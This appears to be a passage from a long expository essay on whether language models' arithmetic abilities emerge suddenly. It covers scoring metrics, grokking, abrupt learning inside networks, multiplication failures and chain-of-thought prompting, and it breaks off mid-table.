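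Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, including BLEU and ROUGE, and still found sharp rises. This evidence is weaker because a metric can give partial credit and still respond sharply to small changes in the error rate, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for BLEU and ROUGE in simulations. BLEU normally multiplies together its match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer without a four-word match can score zero even if every word in it is correct.

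The kink in the loss is harder to explain as an effect of the metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, supports this view. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures during single training runs.

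A third possibility is that jumps are real but partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add. They did hundreds of runs at each network size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the networks write answers backwards and provided hints that marked matching positions.

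At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as networks grew, but someone who trained one network per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. That measure still depends on the single weakest digit, so it is more like exact match than an average over digits would be. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt trends inferred from a single series of models, and OpenAI published only one series for GPT-3.

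### Steps nobody has listed

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of the mirage argument but thinks it is less reassuring than it seems. Many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require several things to go right at once. The chance that all of them do rises much more sharply than the chance that any one does, just as, when coins become more biased toward heads, the chance that ten all land heads rises more sharply than the chance that one does.

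With addition, the parts are known in advance, so anyone can check each digit and watch p improve. With a task such as proving a theorem, people may not know the necessary steps until someone has solved it, and so may have no way to measure gradual progress. A developer could then predict the next model's average loss very accurately and still not know which new problems it will solve.

This seems to me the most important limit on the argument.

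 That makes arithmetic an unusually favourable case: its hidden progress is easy to find because schoolchildren already learn the decomposition.

### How much of GPT-3's jump the scoring explains

The published scores give a rough estimate of per-digit accuracy, p. In OpenAI's three-digit addition test, about half of the sums have three digits and half have four, so the exact-match score should be close to the average of p³ and p⁴. The table shows the value of p that would produce each published score.

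| Parameters | Exact match | Implied per-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.21 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 0.23 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 0.24 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 0.48 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.94 |

Between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, exact match rose almost ninetyfold, while the implied p rose only fourfold. Much of the sudden rise therefore comes from the scoring. But the implied p also rises unevenly, gaining 0.03 over a fivefold increase in model size and then doubling when the size doubles. If these figures are roughly right, the models' accuracy on individual digits also began to improve faster somewhere after 6.7 billion parameters, and a different metric would shrink the jump but not remove it.

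The figures are inferences from the final scores and could be misleading. Most of the small models' few correct answers may have come on unusually easy problems, and GPT-3's tokens often contain several digits, so it did not produce its answers one digit at a time.

A single p also fails to fit sums of different lengths. If p stayed at 0.94, its value for three-digit sums, the largest model would have got 76 percent of four-digit sums and 71 percent of five-digit sums right. It got 26 and 9 percent, which would require a p of about 0.74 and 0.65. Each digit of a long sum is evidently harder than each digit of a short one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the newer models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also became less accurate at addition as the numbers grew longer, though this happened at greater lengths.

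Some digits of an answer are also harder than others. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that errors in the first digit of a sum cluster where a carry has to travel through more than one column. The differences are larger in multiplication. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports, for example, that two Llama 2 models confidently got the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 right but not the last, although the last digit requires only 2 × 2. For two other small models, *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports accuracy above 95 percent on the first and last digits of products and around 10 percent in the middle.

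Such differences affect the two kinds of metric in opposite ways. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.95 on four digits of a six-digit answer and 0.10 on the other two. It gets 67 percent of the digits right on average, but the whole answer right less than 1 percent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.10² = 0.008). If accuracy on the two weak digits then improves to 0.90, exact match rises to 66 percent, while the average per digit rises only from 67 to 93 percent. Exact match overstates the change in the model as a whole, but the average understates the change in the two weak digits. A partial-credit metric could therefore make a sudden gain, such as learning to carry, look like modest progress.

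## Abrupt learning inside the network during training

The GPT-3 scores compare finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also follow one network as it learns by testing copies saved during training (checkpoints), which gives many more data points than OpenAI's eight models. Some changes are still sudden when researchers track the loss on each digit, which has no pass mark that could make a gradual gain look sudden.

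Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer has components called attention heads that move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to the other positions it can read from, and combines their information in those proportions. To add two numbers column by column, for example, some head has to learn to put its weight on the two digits in the same column.

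### Grokking

A network can learn a rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on small tables of operations, including modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Each number was a separate symbol rather than a string of digits, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the problems alone.

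In the best-known run, a network trained on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, each a single adjustment of the parameters. On the other half, it showed very little progress until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The researchers named this delayed rise grokking. The delay grew quickly as they removed training examples. On one task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the problems, removing one more percentage point of the problems raised the typical time to learn the rule by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent makes learning take five to eight times as long.

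Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then took the finished network apart. It had learned to treat addition as rotation. For some whole number k, it represents each number a by the angle 2πka/113, and it adds two numbers by adding their angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

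cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With a single k the margin is tiny, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore used five values of k and added the scores, so that an answer which came close for one k fell well short for the others. When the researchers deleted the five corresponding frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance. When they deleted everything else, it did slightly better than before.

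Once the researchers knew the network's final method, they measured how much of it was present earlier in training. During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised its examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples, so it was gradually shifting from memory to rotation. The loss on new sums stayed flat all this time, then fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network shed the memorised answers. The researchers attribute the shedding to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training and so favours a compact method over many stored answers.

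In this network, the mechanism formed gradually before the score jumped. But Nanda and colleagues found their measures by studying the finished network, and could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also needs fairly specific conditions. Nanda and colleagues' network learned the rule without delay when it trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs, but did not learn it within 40,000 epochs when it trained on 10 or 20 percent. It never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint, although Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules by changing the training setup, and eliminated it on the kind of small arithmetic task where researchers first saw it.

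This makes grokking an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's jump in addition. Grokking requires a set of examples that the network can memorise and then generalise from, and OpenAI found few of the test sums when it searched the training text. The GPT-3 scores also come from models of different sizes at the end of training, so they can't show a delay between memorising and generalising.

### Sudden drops in the training loss

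An experiment in the appendix of the same paper is closer to GPT-3's task. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition and generated new sums at every step, so it almost never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to memorise. Its loss on training sums matched its loss on new ones throughout. Yet the loss fell in bumps, with a sudden drop for each of the six digits in the answer at a different time. One drop began around step 150 and another around step 270, but the second wasn't visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first. The network grokked when the researchers limited its training data to 700 sums.

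In grokking, the training loss is already low when performance on new problems improves. In the addition experiment with endless new sums, the training loss itself stayed high and then dropped, a pattern researchers usually call abrupt learning.

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in missing entries in grids of numbers whose rows follow a common pattern. The loss plateaued early in training and then fell sharply to almost the best possible value, with no change in the training procedure. Before the drop, the network copied its input for the missing entries, but afterwards it predicted them accurately, and its attention heads had developed patterns that fitted the task.

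A network can keep learning while its loss is on a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often reach a partial solution during the plateau while producing repetitive output. Their attention patterns slowly improve before the loss falls, and intervening directly on attention considerably changed the length of the plateau. The repetition also appears early in the training of the Pythia and OLMo language models, but this is weaker evidence that language models acquire particular skills in the same way.

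### Attention patterns in language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such skills in Pythia. The developers of Pythia released checkpoints from throughout training, and from several runs that differ only in the random seed. The researchers used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. They tested four simple skills:

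- copying, in which the model sees a string of tokens and then the same string without its last token, which it must supply;
- repetition in context, in which "atten" has been followed by "tion" earlier in the text and the model must complete it the same way;
- pattern completion, in which the model continues a numbered list;
- indirect object identification, in which a sentence involves John and Mary and the model must work out that Mary is the one who receives something.

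The researchers tested each skill on a single prompt and counted it as learned once the correct token was the most probable one. The correct token's probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump takes less than 1 percent of the run.

This may be less abrupt than it looks, for two reasons. The models process about 2 billion tokens in 1,000 steps, so a gradual rise could occur between checkpoints without being recorded. And although probability is continuous, a hundredfold increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat on a plot from 0 to 1. The increase would be visible in the loss, which depends on the logarithm of the probability.

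Transplanting attention patterns gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. For each skill, the researchers took the first checkpoint that had it and the one just before. They gave both the same prompt, recorded each head's attention pattern in the later model, and forced the corresponding head in the earlier model to use that pattern, leaving the earlier model's other parameters unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much each transplant raised the probability of the correct token, excluding heads that had only shifted attention to the first token of the text. Transplanting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

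The earlier model could already do most of what the skill required once its attention was on the right tokens. No single head was responsible. Copying, for example, needed at least one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy. The test favors the transplants, since the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. They also found that performance jumped at different times for different prompts testing the same skill, so an average over many prompts would probably rise more smoothly than the curve for any one of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

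Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one task, the network received a row of random bits and had to produce a second row. Each output bit recorded whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even, and the network had to learn which input bits to use. When the input had 16 bits and each output bit depended on three of them, the loss fell in separate sudden drops, one for each output bit. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads switched at the same moment from spreading their weight evenly to concentrating it on the relevant bits.

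Longer rows made the task much harder. With 8 bits, the network could learn it however many bits each output depended on. With 32, it almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. When the researchers nudged attention towards the correct bits, the plateaus disappeared, which showed that the difficulty was in finding those bits rather than in the computation. On one version with 16 bits, a network that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000 with this help.

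More heads also helped, perhaps because each one gives the model another chance to learn the right pattern. This may partly explain why larger models learn such skills sooner. The evidence covers only elementary skills in models below a billion parameters, and none of the four language skills is arithmetic.

### How much depends on the random seed

In the Pythia experiments, when a model learned to copy varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned. All ten models learned at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average.

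These results help explain why Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment produced two groups of networks, one that mostly succeeded on longer sums and one that mostly failed. If each network learns a skill at a partly random time, and training stops at a fixed point, some will have learned it by then and others will not. Larger networks tend to learn sooner, so the share that succeeds rises gradually with size, even though each network either has the skill or lacks it.

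Networks still need a minimum size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, no run did well on the longer sums with fewer than three layers or, in a separate series that varied width, fewer than two heads per layer. The first successes appeared abruptly at those sizes, but most runs failed until the networks were considerably larger. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

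Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and retrained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero on a multiple-choice test, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around that level or above. The smaller versions' losses also fell into two groups. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned the modest skill of answering in the required format.

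### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest why the average loss could fall so smoothly even if networks learn skills suddenly. They assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. How often each quantum is needed follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and most only rarely.

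Rank the quanta from most to least used. The model assumes that the share of tokens that depend on quantum number k is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, a network that has learned the first n still pays a penalty on all the tokens that need a later one. Adding up the shares of those later quanta gives

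loss above the floor ∝ n^−α.

If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for other models. With an exponent of 0.083, doubling the number of quanta lowers the loss above the floor by only about 6 percent. The model learns each quantum abruptly, but the overall loss curve looks smooth because there are many quanta and each affects few tokens.

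A network can learn individual skills abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly, as an experiment with an artificial task showed. The task had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law, with the first appearing about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The average loss over all the subtasks fell along a smooth power law.

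The theory fits arithmetic well, since a network would learn a rarely needed skill like three-digit addition late. But the evidence from real language models is much weaker than that from the artificial task. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most, which they interpret as several quanta affecting the same token. That interpretation makes the theory hard to test, because any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of enough small jumps.

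They also tried to find quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank along a power law with exponent −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

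Researchers still use the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, derives from it a scaling law for models that have a limited supply of text. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss depends on model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that a jump on a task need not correspond to one quantum, since a network may have acquired several partial skills together. Three-digit addition involves at least lining up the digits, adding them and carrying, and GPT-3's scores cannot show whether the largest model gained one of these abilities or all of them.

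### Multiplication, where learning can stall

Sometimes the plateau never ends. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and write the answer directly. It got about 1 percent of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better.

The school method of multiplication shows what the network has to keep track of. For two four-digit numbers, every digit of one is multiplied by every digit of the other, which gives 16 partial products. Each belongs to one column of the answer. To get a digit of the answer, one adds the partial products in its column and the carry from the column to the right, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest. The table shows the steps for 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, starting from the units.

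| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The middle columns are the hardest. Column 4 has four partial products, and its carry depends on all the columns before it. Bai and colleagues had the network write the digits of the answer starting with the units, as people do on paper, but without writing the carries. After writing the 9 in column 4, the network needs the carry of 4 for the next column, so it has to work it out again from the original numbers or store it in its internal state.

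The failed network soon learned the first two columns and the last, and later the third, but its loss on columns 4 to 7 plateaued. It got about 81 percent of digits right. If errors were independent and spread evenly across the eight digits, 19 percent of its products would have been correct, but only about 1 percent were.

The researchers then trained the network to estimate the total for each column from the output of two of its attention heads, in addition to predicting the next digit. The two-layer network then got 99 percent of products right. Another two-layer network reached 100 percent when the researchers first trained it with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed those steps. Heads in that network's first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products, and heads in the second layer retrieved the products needed for each column.

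Two layers were therefore enough to do the multiplication, but ordinary training had failed to find the solution. Bai and colleagues attribute this failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that each middle digit depends on many digits elsewhere in the text and the network does not learn to connect them. This explanation fits the findings on attention patterns. However, the added objective supplied an intermediate quantity already known to be useful, which is possible only when someone knows how to solve the task. The comparison of two layers with twelve also does not settle whether a larger model would help. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 percent after training on multiplication.

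Zichao Wei (not the Wei who catalogued emergent abilities) rejects the diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026). He argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row, not from multiplication itself. He arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with just 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Values move diagonally towards the column where they belong, and carries pass from one cell to the next. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network got every test product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.

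Wei's experiment shows that multiplication breaks down into simple local steps, but it does not show that Bai and colleagues were wrong about why a transformer fails when it has to produce the answer directly from two rows of digits. Wei's grid already contained the partial products, so the network did not have to find which digits to multiply. During training, it saw the correct next state of the grid after every step, which is even more help than Bai and colleagues' added objective gave. It also took more steps for longer numbers, about 4,100 at 4,096 bits, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. The highest digit still depends on the lowest, but the information travels one cell at a time. When Wei gave transformers the same grid, they learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

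In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) give better evidence that layout matters. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of two four-digit numbers, with no added objective and no written intermediate steps. It got 1 percent right when the digits were written together and 89 percent when they were separated by spaces. Two more runs with spaces but different seeds reached 80 and 78 percent. The network again learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, but this time it learned them all.

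The researchers also found the carry inside the network, represented as an angle on a ring, much like the angles in the modular addition network, at the space just before the digit it affected. When they replaced the internal state at that space with the state from a problem with a different carry, the network wrote the digit that fitted the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases for one middle column.

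It is still uncertain why the spaces help. A space may give the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without representing the previous one. It may also allow more computation, or make the columns easier to line up. Singh and Strouse found that extra tokens alone did not improve GPT-3.5's addition, but GPT-3.5 had already been trained, whereas the spaces here were present throughout training. Satariyan and colleagues ran the format without spaces only once and have not yet tested these explanations against each other.

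## How writing out intermediate steps changes what a model can compute

The network that failed at four-digit multiplication had to write each digit of the product without writing down the carries, which few people could do either. When researchers began letting language models write out their working before the answer, scores on multi-step problems rose steeply, sometimes with no change to the model's parameters. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and it helps partly because of how a transformer produces text.

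### A fixed amount of computation for each token

The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, and each forward pass goes through them once. A layer does many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. Any sequence of dependent steps therefore has to fit into 96 layers, whether the question is 2 + 2 or 347 × 586. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this is at least part of the reason language models struggled with algorithms, since a model cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it answers. Tests of OpenAI's Codex fit this explanation. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), its success rate on problems made of chained text operations fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation.

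Later passes can use some of the work of earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced it. If the network computes a carry in layer 60 while processing one token, later tokens can use that result only from layer 61 upwards. Writing the carry down removes this restriction, because the written token enters the next pass at the first layer and all 96 layers can build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With 100 tokens of working, up to 9,600 layers can act one after another.

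The text also serves as a memory. Nye and colleagues point out that a model can look back at a written carry instead of keeping it in its internal state. Writing a step also forces the choice of a single token. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a carry of 1 and the software writes the 1, the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the next step. But if the carry should have been 2, every later step that depends on it uses a wrong number.

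### One multiplication, two ways

Suppose a model is asked for the product of 347 and 586, which is 203,342, and each digit is its own token. If the model answers immediately, it has to write the 2 first, before it has written anything that could help. The largest part of the product, 347 × 500 = 173,500, begins with a 1, and the total passes 200,000 only after adding 347 × 80 = 27,760. The 3 in the thousands place is no easier, because it depends on every digit of both numbers, and having already written 2 and 0 helps little in finding it.

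A model that writes out the school method starts with nine small products.

| Multiply 347 by | Units digit, 7 | Tens digit, 4 | Hundreds digit, 3 | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42: write 2, carry 4 | 24 + 4 = 28: write 8, carry 2 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 2,082 |
| 80 | 56: write 6, carry 5 | 32 + 5 = 37: write 7, carry 3 | 24 + 3 = 27 | 27,760 |
| 500 | 35: write 5, carry 3 | 20 + 3 = 23: write 3, carry 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 173,500 |

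It then adds the three rows, starting from the right:

- units: 2
- tens: 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1
- hundreds: 0 + 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1
- thousands: 2 + 7 + 3 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1
- ten thousands: 2 + 7 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
- hundred thousands: 1 + 1 = 2

Each of these fifteen steps needs only the times tables or a short addition, but all of them must be right. A model that gets each step right with probability q therefore gets the product right with probability q¹⁵, which is 86 percent for q = 0.99, 21 percent for q = 0.9 and 4 percent for q = 0.8.

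Suppose the same model gets 5 percent of such products right when it answers at once. Writing out the steps then helps only if q¹⁵ exceeds 0.05, which requires q to be above 0.82. A model just below that level does slightly worse with written steps, while one that gets 99 percent of steps right does far better. A moderate gain in reliability on small steps can therefore change written steps from slightly harmful to very helpful.

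In practice, a model may need more than fifteen steps, because it also has to find the right digits and put the results in the right places. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, designed training texts that write out these steps for a small Llama model. For 5847 × 2, the text shows each digit's position and product, the sum with the carry, whether that sum reaches 10, and the partial result with the new digit written on the left.

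### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers with a fixed number of layers within a class called TC⁰, which limits the problems they can solve in one pass for inputs of any length. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of simple counting gates can solve when the circuit may grow wider as the input gets longer but must keep the same number of layers.

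Some easily stated problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of any length only by writing intermediate steps, under the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives similar evidence for the problem of determining from a list of links whether a path connects two points.

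What a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that it stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for any problem that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can solve in one pass over the input. The cup problem is one of these, since five cups have only 120 possible arrangements. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes to Merrill and Sabharwal the result that, with a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, it can carry out any computation.

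These theorems do not explain why language models fail at multiplication, because multiplication belongs to TC⁰. Small networks have also learned to multiply in practice, including Bai and colleagues' two-layer network once it had a suitable training signal. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer model with 117 million parameters and represented each number as a single token containing its binary digits. They report that small models trained this way learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. For numbers of ordinary length, then, written steps probably help mainly because ordinary training teaches a model the small steps much more easily than the whole calculation.

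### When written steps help and when they hurt

In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theory of learning. They treat a chain of thought as a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier questions and answers. To find 7 × 26, for example, a model might compute 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. They show that the expected error after such a chain is at most the sum of two parts.

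One part of the error is the error the model would make on the final question if every earlier step were correct. In the example, the final question is 140 + 42. A model trained on many additions can answer it even if it has never seen 7 × 26. Written steps reduce this part of the error when they replace an unfamiliar question with familiar ones.

The other part comes from asking the wrong final question. If the model computes 7 × 2 as 15, it goes on to 10 × 15 = 150 and 150 + 42 = 192. The later arithmetic is correct, but the initial error of 1 has become an error of 10.

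How quickly such errors can grow depends on two quantities. One measures how much a small change in a question can change the model's answer, and the other how much a change in earlier questions and answers can change the next question. Let r be their product. For a chain of K questions, Zhang and colleagues obtain a limit on the second part of the error that, in the main case, is proportional to

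1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−2).

With 21 questions, the sum is about 2 if r is 0.5, 20 if r is 1, and more than a million if r is 2. So the error may stay bounded, grow in proportion to the length of the chain, or grow exponentially. It can also grow exponentially when r is below 1, if the model's answers are stable but the rule that generates the questions is not. Without any such stability, the error can be as large as the scoring allows, even if the model's answer to every possible question is almost right.

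These are worst cases. The researchers constructed problems that reach the limit, so no tighter bound holds in general, but typical chains may do much better. The theory also assumes that the steps and their number are fixed in advance. A real model has to find its own steps, and it may go back and correct a mistake.

### Scratchpads for long addition

Nye and colleagues were among the first to test written steps on a large scale. They fine-tuned language models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. In one version, the models learned to give only the sum, while in the other they first filled in what the researchers called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and finally the answer, 86. Spaces kept the digits in separate tokens.

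Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add numbers of up to eight digits, while even the largest model without one failed. The researchers also tested nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the training problems. The models without scratchpads failed completely on these, while those with scratchpads improved steadily with size.

The scratchpad models had an advantage in training because they saw every intermediate result as well as the answer. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers took models that had already learned to use a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. The retrained models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad. Having the steps available while answering evidently made the difference.

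Scratchpads did not always help, because a model has to learn the steps before it can benefit from writing them. When the researchers trained a model with 137 billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs, using only 374 programming tasks, it solved 5 percent of the test tasks with a scratchpad and 10 percent without. After they added 17,000 programs the model had written, it solved 17 percent with a scratchpad and 5 percent without.

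### Solved examples that show the working

Nye and colleagues mostly relied on further training, but Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out solutions to eight word problems, with the reasoning in plain sentences, and put them before a new problem. They then compared the results with those from examples that gave only the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. The GPT-3 models are versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and the researchers inferred their sizes.

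| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The same prompt tripled the score of the largest models and lowered that of the smallest. The researchers describe the small models' reasoning as fluent but illogical, and it often never reached an answer. The break-even calculation for multiplication would predict this pattern. If a typical problem took five steps, a model scoring 2.4 percent would get each step right 47 percent of the time, and a model scoring 46.9 percent would get each step right 86 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model would have needed about 53 percent per step to match its score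 from answering directly.

Wei, Wang and colleagues call the benefit an emergent ability that appears at around 100 billion parameters. The GPT-3 scores fit that description, but again there is a large gap in size between the two largest models. PaLM also came in a middle size, and its score with written steps rose by 26 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 27 points from 62 to 540 billion, a similar multiple of size. At 62 billion parameters, writing out the steps already tripled the model's score.

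Writing out steps made little difference on problems that need only one step. On the easiest set, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent, while on MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, it rose from 33.8 to 91.7 percent.

The researchers also tested other explanations on Google's LaMDA, which scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with answers only and 14.3 percent with written steps. It scored 6.4 percent when prompted to write a row of dots before answering, and 6.1 percent when prompted to give the reasoning after the answer. So extra tokens alone did not help. Dots provide more forward passes, but a dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The test isn't conclusive because LaMDA wasn't trained to use dots this way.

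Few of the largest models' remaining errors were calculation mistakes. When the researchers used a calculator to solve the equations in the written steps, GPT-3's score rose only from 46.9 to 49.6 percent and PaLM's from 56.9 to 58.6 percent. The gains on word problems are therefore mainly evidence about how well models break a problem into the right steps, and much less about how well they multiply long numbers.

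### One added phrase

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the solved examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then added a second phrase to prompt it for the final number. The table shows one GPT-3 model's percentage scores with different prompts.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
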